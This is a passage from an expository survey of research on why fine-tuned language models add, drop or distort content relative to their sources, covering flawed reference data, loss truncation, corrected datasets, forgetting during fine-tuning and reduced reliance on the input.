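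Generated text also varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, although some of this variation came from randomness in generating the answers. The score doesn't measure lost meaning, but there is no obvious reason why faithfulness should vary less.

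Chance could explain some odd results in studies of small datasets. For instance, Luo and colleagues cite earlier results in which BART's PARENT score on descriptions of people rose from 37.8 with 50 examples to 47.4 with 200, then fell to 45.5 with 500. A larger dataset shouldn't make a model less faithful, so the drop may just reflect a lucky sample of 200 or an unlucky one of 500.

Few recent experiments seem to vary the number of examples and measure faithfulness. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) comes close, but it fine-tuned models that answer questions about images. It used between 50 and 2,000 images, with data designed to reduce hallucinations. Accuracy on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture generally rose with more data and then levelled off. Four different subsets of about 500 images gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of examples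 matters less at that size if the data targets the errors directly. This comparison doesn't show how much the results would differ between two samples of 50 images.

Li and Liang's design, which uses several samples and two seeds for each, is sensible for small datasets. Retraining on a single sample with new seeds would not be enough, because if the sample doesn't contain "unless", changing the seed won't add it.

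## Training pairs that themselves drop or add content

A sample of 50 public notices that includes one with "unless" can still train a model to drop the condition, if the person who wrote the reference left it out. Suppose the reference for the clinic notice is just "After 4 p.m. the clinic can turn away people without an appointment." The loss then falls when the model gives a higher probability to ending the sentence there. If the reference adds "because it has fewer staff then", the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to a reason that isn't in the source. The loss is computed as if every reference were correct, so a model that imitates its references also learns their omissions and additions.

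In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue that the usual log loss makes models especially sensitive to bad references, because a model has to give some probability to every reference it might meet. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an invented reason in a reference, that reason adds 9.2 to the loss, as much as 87 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each.

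Rare additions should do limited damage in a large dataset. If 5% of the references add a reason and nothing in the sources predicts which ones, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of about 5% to adding a reason, so its most probable output doesn't include one. The risk is greater in a small dataset. At the same 5% rate, a sample of 50 pairs has about a 10% chance of containing five or more such references, which is at least double the usual share. Training also passes over a small dataset many times. If the only two notices about clinics both come with an invented reason, the model may learn from the repetition to add a reason whenever a notice mentions a clinic.

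### Unsupported content in news summaries

Some standard datasets contain far more than 5% bad references. The collection of BBC articles that many summarization studies use, called XSum, is the best-known case. When Maynez and colleagues checked models' summaries of 500 articles, they also had the annotators check the references. In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. (Some later papers round this to 70%.)

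The cause is how the dataset was built. Each reference is the introductory sentence that the journalist put before the article, and the dataset separates the two, so a first name or job title that appears only in the introduction is missing from the source. Journalists could also draw on their own knowledge. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, while the summary says "President Obama".

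The journalists' reference summaries contained additions in 73.1% of cases and distortions in 7.4%. The four models that Maynez and colleagues tested made additions slightly less often, in 63.3% to 71.5% of summaries, but distorted the article more than twice as often, in 16.9% to 19.9%. Imitation could therefore explain the additions, but not most of the distortions. The journalists' additions were also presumably true, whereas the models' were nearly always false. A model can learn from such references to give a person's full name, but this doesn't supply the first name of someone it has never encountered.

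### When models learn to copy and when they learn to add

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the large versions of BART and PEGASUS on XSum, on 50,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and on interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. They saved each model at ten points during fine-tuning and had every saved version summarize 800 held-out texts from the same dataset. They measured how many word sequences the summaries copied from the source and used an automatic classifier to find sentences with factual errors.

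All the models copied heavily at first and less as training went on. On XSum, where the references copy little, BART came close to the references' level after 10% of training and PEGASUS after about 30%. On the other two datasets, the models never got down to the references' level. Goyal and colleagues think the models had overfitted to the easy examples. BART gave much higher probability to references that copied a lot than to those that copied little, and it generates text by choosing probable tokens.

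For the CNN and Daily Mail articles and the interviews, factual errors tended to increase as copying decreased, although the researchers had expected errors to become rarer with training. On XSum, errors kept increasing gradually even after copying had levelled off, so a further drop in copying can't explain the later errors.

One XSum article reports that army explosives experts dealt with a suspect package at offices used by the MP for East Belfast. The reference summary contains the words "package" and "Party", but the article supports only "package". The model predicted "package" with high confidence early in training, but learned "Party" later and with less confidence. This order makes sense because naming the object an article is about works for thousands of articles, while predicting "Party" requires a more specific association.

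### Loss truncation

If unsupported tokens have a higher loss than supported ones, training can skip them. Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which ignores whole examples with a high loss. Goyal and colleagues applied the idea to single tokens:

1. Train in the usual way for the first K steps.
2. After that, compute the loss lₜ of each reference token as before, and find the threshold q below which p percent of the last 10,000 token losses lie.
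3. Set the loss of every token above q to zero, and update the weights using only the rest:

L = Σₜ lₜ × 1[lₜ < q]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four tokens have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 3.0, and q is 0.5. The fourth loss is dropped, so the total falls from 3.6 to 0.6 and the model no longer learns to predict that token.

On XSum, Goyal and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps and began truncating the loss after 5,000, with p = 50, so the loss then excluded about half of the tokens. In one reference summary, the "flanker Jack Lam" had signed a two-year contract "until 2018" with a "Championship club". The article didn't include his first name or the division, and truncation removed "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018" from the loss. It also removed the first part of "flanker", a word that wasn't in the article, but kept the ending "-er", which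 is easy to predict from the first part.

After truncation started, the rate of factual errors dropped below that of ordinary BART, while copying and ROUGE stayed about the same. Ignoring whole summaries with a high loss did no better than ordinary training. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because three or four wrong words in a twenty-word summary have too little effect on its average loss. They measured the drop in errors only with the automatic classifier.

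A high loss can also come from good rewording. In a reference summary about a goalkeeper's appeal against a ban, the tokens with a high loss included "partially successful", a fair description that doesn't appear in the article. To make models copy less, Goyal and colleagues reversed the method and trained only on tokens with a high loss. Truncation could therefore remove some of the new wording that a rewriting model is supposed to learn.

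Loss truncation also has to start before the model has learned the unsupported content. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tried a version that uses only the loss on names, dates and numbers to decide which examples to ignore. On XSum, it reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported name, date or number only from 76.9% to 75.5%. But they started with a BART model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on XSum. After one more pass, the model's average loss was 0.95 on unsupported names, dates and numbers and 1.35 on supported ones, so a high loss no longer indicated missing support. The same could happen after many passes over a small dataset, once the model has memorized the references.

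### Invented experiences in dialogue

Reference responses in dialogue datasets may add content because people like to talk about themselves. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person answers another using a short passage from Wikipedia. When asked about surfing, one participant wrote "I absolutely love to surf", a personal statement that a Wikipedia passage cannot support.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 training responses from each of three such datasets. They then fine-tuned three models on each dataset and had the same linguists check 200 responses per model. The models were GPT-2; DoHA, which builds on BART; and CTRL, a GPT-2 with extra tokens that steer it towards objective, supported statements. The table gives the share of responses that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

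| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 clearly amplified the hallucinations in its training data. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of responses with no supported content rose from 19.7% in the training data to 66.0% in GPT-2's output. DoHA's increases on the first two datasets could be due to chance in samples of 200, but its increase on TopicalChat is too large for that. CTRL hallucinated much less than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its responses there were supported but uncooperative, mostly because it copied the passage and ignored the conversation.

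The hallucination rates for the human-written responses would be lower under a narrower definition. Dziri and colleagues counted opinions and personal experiences as hallucinations, and these made up about half of the hallucinated content in each dataset. Such remarks are normal between people, but a model that imitates them will describe experiences it hasn't had.

It is uncertain why GPT-2's output contained more hallucination than its references. Dziri and colleagues mention exposure bias, the loss's sensitivity to bad references, associations from pretraining, and the random choice of tokens during generation, but they did not test these explanations separately.

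### Omissions in simplified text

References in simplification datasets mostly leave content out. Devaraj and colleagues checked references from two datasets and the outputs of models trained on them. Wikilarge pairs sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia. Newsela contains news stories that professional editors rewrote for several reading levels, and the researchers used the simplest level. The table compares the test-set references with the outputs of a fine-tuned T5.

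| | Wikilarge references | T5, Wikilarge | Newsela references | T5, Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, main idea kept | 18.0% | 14.4% | 40.8% | 43.7% |
| Omission, main idea lost | 3.5% | 3.2% | 42.9% | 26.9% |
| Addition | 6.6% | 2.4% | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Distortion | 7.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

T5 lost the main idea about eight times as often on Newsela as on Wikilarge, and its omissions were mostly about as common as those in the references. This is good evidence that T5 learned from each dataset how much to leave out, although the news sentences may also have been harder to simplify. T5 didn't amplify the errors overall, and it made fewer additions than the editors.

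Devaraj and colleagues conclude that distortions come from the models, because the models generally produced more of them than the references contained. T5 doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since on Wikilarge it distorted far fewer sentences than the references did, while Access, a model without pretraining, distorted 26.8%. Pretraining may have helped T5, but the two models also differ in other ways.

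Many of the omissions in Newsela arose when researchers split the stories into sentence pairs. The editors rewrote whole articles, so they could move a detail into the next sentence without losing it. In one pair, the original quotes a creative director on the cost of making sausage and mentions in passing that his company has projects in China and elsewhere in Asia. The simplified reference reads "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia." The quotation may well appear elsewhere in the simplified story, but a model trained on this pair learns to drop the main statement and keep the aside.

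### Marking the deletions that the task requires

These omissions may not be errors, because simplifying a text often means leaving things out. A reader who struggles with long sentences may be better off without the titles of two songs. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), which describes a scheme for judging simplifications edit by edit, accepts deletions of unnecessary or complicated content. Annotators rate each deletion by how relevant the deleted information was to the main idea, but the paper notes that relevance depends on the reader, the subject and the annotator.

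Some deletions are justified, but that doesn't make the references safe to imitate. According to *InfoLossQA* (2024), professional editors commonly delete content on purpose, but earlier research found that they also delete too much and that models tend to do the same. The paper also cites user studies by Agrawal and Carpuat in which deletions were a major cause of poorer reading comprehension. A source paired only with its reference doesn't indicate which deletions the editor had good reason to make.

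A dataset can supply some of this information by marking the edits. *Med-EASi* (Basu, Vasu and colleagues, 2023) does this for 1,979 pairs of medical texts and simpler versions. Medical experts and trained crowdworkers marked deletions, replacements and explanations, as well as insertions that change only the style. In a sentence about uterine cancer, for example, the marks show that "starts" replaces "emerges". In the clinic notice, an annotator could mark "walk-in" for replacement and leave the condition with "unless" unmarked, which would give a model evidence that the condition should stay.

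Basu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on about 1,400 of the pairs. They scored the models with SARI, which compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in the references. On held-out pairs, the model scored 39.1 with plain source text and 40.9 when the words to replace or explain were marked. SARI's deletion component rose from 67.8 to 75.2. Models that had to predict the marks themselves did worse than the one without marks, so the gain depends on someone supplying the marks.

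Even then, experts judged that only 22% of 50 outputs from the best model did what the user asked. According to one source text, doctors need CT to see bone changes at the base of the skull accurately, because MRI shows them less clearly. The model wrote "Computed tomography (CT) also helps to assess these changes." This explained the abbreviation, but it weakened the requirement for CT and left out the skull and the comparison with MRI. The marks record only that an editor deleted something, so an annotator would still need to judge whether the deletion was acceptable.

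### Correcting the references

The clearest way to test whether bad references cause bad outputs is to correct the references and retrain the same model. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 21,447 wizard responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, 84.7% of those in the selected conversations. For example, a response in which the wizard claimed to love surfing was changed to one in which a bot says it can't surf but can explain what a surfer does. In a check of 500 edited responses, 94.4% were faithful to the passage.

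Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of T5's responses after training on the original data and 23.2% after training on the corrected data, even though the corrected training set was a third as large. Loss truncation on the original data reduced the figure to 42.5%, so correcting the references helped more than ignoring the difficult ones. An automatic classifier gave much lower figures for models trained on the corrected data, including 4.3% for T5 and 5.6% for DialoGPT, but Dziri and colleagues had trained the classifier on the same edits. Human raters still found hallucinations about four times as often in T5's responses as in the corrected references, so bad references were not the only cause.

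Software can make simpler corrections. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, looked for names, numbers and dates in XSum references that did not match anything in the article. If the article contained a similar item, they used that instead, so "Mikel Arteta" became "Arteta" when the article gave only his surname. Otherwise they deleted the unmatched item and the words that depended on it grammatically.

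With replacement alone, the share of output sentences that an automatic checker classified as unfaithful fell from 59.3% to 55.1%. With replacement and deletion together, it fell to 39.0%. All these versions started from a model that Wan and Bansal pretrained for faithfulness. The complete system added a training objective that contrasts faithful summaries with false ones, and a mask token in the input that imitates the pretraining task, which together lowered the figure only slightly further, to 38.7%. Human raters judged 39.7% of the complete system's summaries factual, compared with 24.7% for BART-base, and found the two systems' summaries about equally informative.

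Correcting a reference by deleting a name may leave an awkward sentence, and a model trained on many such references could learn to leave out names that the source does contain. A program that checks only names, numbers and dates would miss a reference that changes "may" to "must".

### What carries over to small datasets

Most of these results come from large datasets. XSum has about 204,000 training pairs, Newsela 96,000 and Wikilarge 296,000. The order of learning on XSum doesn't transfer directly to a few thousand pairs. Goyal and colleagues used 16 examples per step, so the 10,000 steps in their truncation experiment covered less than one pass through the data. Ten passes over 2,000 pairs take only 1,250 steps at that batch size, fewer than they ran before saving their first XSum model. Training on the small set might therefore stop before the model learns many unsupported details, but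 it would also repeat each bad reference ten times.

An experiment by Wan and Bansal suggests that stopping training early is not enough to keep summaries faithful. They fine-tuned models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 XSum examples for up to 2,000 steps. Without their corrections and contrastive objective, summaries became less faithful with as few as 10 examples. If those examples were typical of XSum, seven or eight of the ten references contained something unsupported. With both measures, the share of unfaithful sentences fell as the number of examples grew. The experiment didn't test the two measures separately, but on the full dataset the corrections accounted for nearly all the improvement.

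Flores and Cohan found a similar problem in 3,568 training pairs of medical abstracts and plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Some of the summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is not in the abstract. BART fine-tuned on these pairs learned to write this sentence with incorrect dates. A reader could easily take such a date as a sign that the summary is reliable.

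Of the model's outputs, 69.3% contained a name, number, date or medical condition that was missing from the source. Ordinary loss truncation cut this share to 42.7%, and the version based on names and similar items cut it to 20.6%. But the second version also lowered the overlap with the references from a ROUGE score of 44.7 to 21.8, so it may have avoided errors partly by leaving out content. Ordinary loss truncation worked much better on about 1,400 pairs from Med-EASi, where it cut the share from 35.7% to 4.6% and slightly increased the overlap.

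Discarding bad pairs makes a small dataset even smaller. When Flores and Cohan removed every Cochrane pair whose reference contained an unsupported item, only 245 pairs were left, and 37.1% of the resulting model's outputs still contained unsupported items. Removing only the offending sentences kept 3,479 pairs, and the figure was 42.1%. Some of the remaining errors may come from XSum, since this BART too had been fine-tuned on it. A developer who starts from a published summarizer may also inherit faults from the references it was trained on.

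Recent small models also learn false content readily, at least when it follows a pattern. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted between 25% and 100% of the answers in a dataset of 11,265 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on it. In one version, the corrupted answers contradicted what the instruction asked for. Many models adopted this pattern when only a quarter of the answers were corrupted, and their grammar remained nearly perfect. Larger models generally learned it more readily.

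When the corrupted answers instead came from unrelated questions, accuracy declined gradually, and the models gave mostly irrelevant answers only when nearly all their training answers were irrelevant. A model can learn a consistent fault as it would any other rule, but random mismatches give it little to generalize from. If this also holds for rewriting, an annotator who regularly drops conditions could do more harm than a few sources paired with the wrong references. The experiment used question answering and much heavier corruption than a careful dataset would contain, so it doesn't show how many wrong references a set of 200 pairs could include without harming the model.

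## How fine-tuning weakens a model's use of its input

A fine-tuned model may stop using its source even when the references are correct. Fine-tuning may overwrite skills that the model needs for reading, such as linking "unless" to the statement it limits. It may also train the model to ignore the source. If every clinic in a set of public notices closes at 5 p.m., the model can learn to write "5 p.m." without using the notice, and this produces no errors on the training pairs.

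These two faults need different remedies. If fine-tuning destroys a skill, the developer has to protect it during training or teach it again afterwards. If the model still has the skill but has learned not to use it, other training examples, or even a different prompt format, may get the model to use it again.

### Forgetting in dialogue models

In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to the conversation it is answering. They pretrained an encoder-decoder on 100 million sentences of news to produce each sentence from the ones before it. They then fine-tuned it on one of three datasets: DailyDialog (about 11,000 everyday conversations), Switchboard (1,100 telephone calls) or a collection of film scripts.

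The experiment measured the model's sensitivity to the conversation so far by either shuffling its words or removing 30% of them, then recording how much the perplexity of the real reply rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is higher when the model predicts the reply less well. If a model ignores the conversation, damaging it should not change the perplexity.

| Rise in perplexity | DailyDialog, shuffled | DailyDialog, words removed | Switchboard, shuffled | Switchboard, words removed |
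|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 12% | 28% | 4% | 5% |
| Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning | 41% | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| With a penalty for changing the weights | 26% | 46% | 19% | 25% |
| With mix-review | 60% | 108% | 19% | 30% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's perplexity rose by 110% when words were shuffled and by 105% when words were missing. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed much of the sensitivity the model gained in pretraining.

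However, He and colleagues don't say which text they used for the pretrained model's figures. If it was news, the difference may partly reflect that a news sentence depends much more on the sentence before it than a telephone reply does. Telephone replies often depend very little on what was just said. When the researchers had a model produce its most probable replies for Switchboard, about a third were "um-hum". A model that learns to predict such replies will become less sensitive to its input even if it hasn't forgotten anything.

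The results for mix-review are better evidence of forgetting, because they compare models on the same conversations. Mix-review adds randomly chosen pretraining text to each pass over the dialogue data, using less each time. With 100,000 dialogue turns, for example, the first pass might include 400,000 sentences of news and the second 360,000. On DailyDialog, the model fine-tuned this way was about as sensitive to missing words as the pretrained model. Sensitivity improved much less on Switchboard, as one would expect if its replies depend less on the conversation.

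Mix-review also made the models more informative. Users who chatted with the DailyDialog models about topics in the news rated the mix-review model higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned one for knowledge (3.40 compared with 2.82) and consistency (4.75 compared with 4.28). But a model that responds more closely to its input also does so when the input is hostile, and the worst of ten replies to "i will kill" was "i will kill you".

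The penalty for changing the weights adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current weights and θ₀ the pretrained ones. It was less successful, and on DailyDialog it left the model less sensitive to its input than ordinary fine-tuning did. He and colleagues found that fine-tuned models stayed very close to the pretrained weights anyway, although their predictions differed a great deal. A small change to the weights can therefore greatly change how a model treats its input.

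### Representational collapse and feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also discard information that the new task doesn't need. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) call this loss of generally useful information from a model's internal vectors "representational collapse" in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*.

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They then froze its weights and trained one new layer on top for each of six other language tasks. The new layer could use only the information still in RoBERTa's vectors. On all six tasks, vectors from ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results than vectors from methods that discourage large changes.

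One of these methods adds a penalty to the loss:

L + λ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

Here p is the model's output distribution for an input, and q is its output distribution for the same input with a little random noise added to its vectors. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. If p gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the two terms, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), are 0.23 and 0.31. If the noise doesn't change the output, both are zero.

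With this penalty, BART's ROUGE score for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 24.2 to 30.3, but its score for CNN and Daily Mail articles rose only from 44.2 to 44.4. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were more faithful. The penalty would not necessarily make them so, because it trains the model to keep its output the same when a little noise is added to its input. But the noise is probably far smaller than the difference between "can" and "must", so the model should still be able to respond to real differences in wording.

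*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how fine-tuning can do damage that doesn't show up on the training data. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2a + 2b, where a and b are two input numbers. Pretraining has already produced a useful feature, a + b, so the final layer only has to multiply it by 2. This multiplier starts at 1, and b is 0 in every training example.

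If training changes only the multiplier, it rises to 2 and the model correctly computes 2a + 2b. If training also changes the feature, the multiplier and the feature's weight on a both start at 1 and receive the same gradient, so they both rise to √2 (about 1.41), where their product is 2. The weight on b stays at 1 because b is 0 in every training example, so that weight receives no gradient. The model now computes 1.41 × (1.41a + b) = 2a + 1.41b, which is right for every training example but wrong whenever b isn't 0.

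Kumar and colleagues call this "feature distortion" and prove that it occurs in two-layer linear networks under certain conditions. They also tested the idea on image classifiers, for instance by training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings. On images like those in training, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for training only the final layer. On unfamiliar kinds of images, full fine-tuning did worse, averaging 59.3% compared with 66.2%. Stopping the training early didn't close the gap. Training the final layer first and then the whole model gave the highest accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, at 85.7% and 68.9%.

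Feature distortion may be less of a problem for a rewriting model. In the theory, features become distorted because they adapt to a final layer that starts out wrong. BART and T5 keep their output layer from pretraining, whereas the image classifiers had a new final layer. But Kumar and colleagues point out that with very few training examples, even ordinary test inputs may contain something absent from training. Feature distortion would also fit the results on unseen topics, where full fine-tuning of the medium GPT-2 did much worse than prefix-tuning.

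### How new facts displace old ones

More recent work shows that forgetting can be selective. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model had to answer from memory, such as "What is the capital of France?" They tried each question with 20 prompts and called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

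In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, but didn't fall when the researchers left those facts out. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

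Self-distillation prevented most of the loss. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy, called the teacher. They then continued on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ τ² × mean over tokens of KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z / τ))

where L_task is the usual loss and z stands for the logits. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the teacher's probabilities. They set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, which makes the probabilities more extreme before comparing them. Logits of 2 and 1, for example, normally give 73% and 27%, but give 88% and 12% when τ is 0.5. Accuracy on the held-out facts now fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as before.

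Freezing some of the weights also worked, but it had a drawback. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. The table shows accuracy after training one kind of layer or both.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts used in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
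| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. Training just part of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, with 24.2% of new facts learned and 88.3% accuracy on the held-out ones. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mainly on how many new facts the model learns. (An appendix to the paper states that training the whole attention block isn't enough to prevent forgetting, but this conflicts with the paper's own figures.)

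Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. Training on new facts might teach the model to give an answer even when it has not learned one. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

Researchers invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with random codes it never fell by more than 4. If the cause were a habit of guessing or a shortage of room, both kinds should have done similar damage.

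They also mixed names and codes to vary the similarity to real places. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew with similarity, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures and 10.3 for realistic names. This makes interference the most convincing of the three explanations, at least for facts of this kind.

A simple model of memory predicts the same pattern. If each subject has a vector k, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old subject's possible answers by

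learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

where the answer term depends on the answers involved and the last factor measures how much the two vectors overlap. If Milan's vector is (1, 0) and Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), the overlap is 0.8, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. If a code has the vector (0, 1), the overlap is 0 and Milan isn't affected.

The remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data. Training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak. With self-distillation it fell 1.7 points, and with only the attention layers trained it fell 0.9. Training only the attention layers made the model slightly worse at following instructions, but self-distillation did not.

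These tests all measure recall of facts, not fidelity to a source. A model could forget that Milan is in Italy and still copy "Milan, Italy" correctly from a document. Forgetting might even help in some cases, since the model would be less likely to replace what is in the source with what it remembers. But the findings are another reason to avoid references that add details the source doesn't support. If a reference adds a first name that isn't in the source, the model may learn it as a new fact, which could disturb what it knows about people with similar names.

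### When the model doesn't need the source

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on its input even though it is still able to use it. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured context reliance, which is how far a model follows its input when the input contradicts what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models every 50 steps.

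In one test passage, Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030. A model that still names Kabul as the capital is relying on memory instead of the passage. Other tests used altered biographies of 500 real people and instructions to end a well-known saying with the wrong word.

During fine-tuning on TULU, Llama-2's accuracy on the invented world events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then declined. Its average accuracy across the tests rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on standard benchmarks, including one on reading comprehension. The same rise and fall occurred with the other models and datasets, and also when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the input.

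Goyal and colleagues then tested possible causes with Llama-2. To check whether the model had learned more facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mentioned countries or capitals. Reliance on altered passages about capitals still declined. To check whether Alpaca contained too many questions without a source, they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that had one, and reliance again declined. It also declined when they fine-tuned the model on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear word for word in the accompanying passage.

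The decline in context reliance depended on whether the model needed the source to answer the training examples. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for, a passage about his career adds little to what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers measured the model's loss on each answer without its source and removed the quarter of examples with the lowest loss. Context reliance barely declined after training on the rest of Alpaca, and it didn't decline at all with SQuAD.

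Teacher forcing can also make the source unnecessary. Suppose the task is to list the top five goal scorers from a country named in the source. Once the reference has supplied the first player, the model can guess the country and predict the other four from memory. The same often happens with rewriting pairs. For example, after "turn away people without an", the model can predict "appointment" without using the clinic notice that is the source.

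Examples that the model can answer from memory do little harm at first, because training changes the model most where it predicts words badly. Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 when only the source can supply it, and 0.7 when the model also remembers it. The gradients (1 minus the probability) are 0.9 and 0.3, so training mostly teaches the model to use the source. Later, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.90, with gradients of 0.01 and 0.10. The examples it can answer from memory now have more influence, and they push the model back towards relying on memory.

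Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in a simplified one-layer transformer, where attention to the source increases in the first training step and decreases in the second. They also prove that training can make the model memorize answers that it at first needed the source to find. Those examples then also reinforce reliance on memory. Attention to the source also rose and then fell in Llama-2, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

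The remedies were only partly successful. Adding examples that contradict the model's knowledge, equal to 10% of Alpaca, helped with the altered biographies but not the sayings, and it lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that control where the model attends helped on the invented events but not on the other two tests.

The tests are a limited guide to rewriting because most sources don't contradict common knowledge. They are most relevant to a source with an unexpected detail, such as a person whose nationality doesn't match their name. The models tested also date from 2023, and the experiments with misleading passages showed that newer ones such as GPT-5.2 can follow their input too readily.

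### Removing the chat template

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that changing the prompt's format often restores a fine-tuned model's ability to use a source, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased it. They asked models to retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park that was hidden in a long, unrelated text. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 27 billion weights with the versions that their developers had fine-tuned on instructions.

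Most of the fine-tuned models did worse than their pretrained counterparts when the prompt included the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Without the template, they made far fewer errors, and some did better than the pretrained models. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the sentence's keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must still have been able to find the sentence.

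When the template marked text as the user's, the models' attention shifted from that text to the assistant's part. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this in Llama-2-13B-Chat by reducing attention to everything except the user's text. Retrieval with the template rose to 93.8%, recovering less than half of the loss. Scores on DROP, a test that requires calculations with facts from a passage, fell slightly. Reduced attention is therefore probably only part of the cause.

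This is good evidence against permanent forgetting, but only for a simple skill. Finding an odd sentence in a long text is much easier than preserving every condition in a rewrite. The models were also nearly perfect on some versions of the test, so a modest loss of ability could have gone unnoticed.

Wang and colleagues suspected that training on examples that didn't require the user's text had taught the models to neglect it. They used attention in a small fine-tuned model to estimate how much each answer in three instruction datasets depended on the user's text. By their main threshold, only 10% to 23% of the instructions needed it. They added a special token to these instructions during training and to the prompts during testing.

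The token improved accuracy on SQuAD by at most 3 points, for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Retrieval of the hidden sentence improved much more in some cases. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, retrieval rose from 33.8% to 70.1%, but the model's rating on general instructions fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. With another dataset, both retrieval and the general rating improved.

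### Training on tasks that require the source

Training mainly on examples that require a source makes models more faithful to the source, but they may lose other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in both directions. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and summarize articles, then trained it on general instruction data from which they had removed examples with a source.

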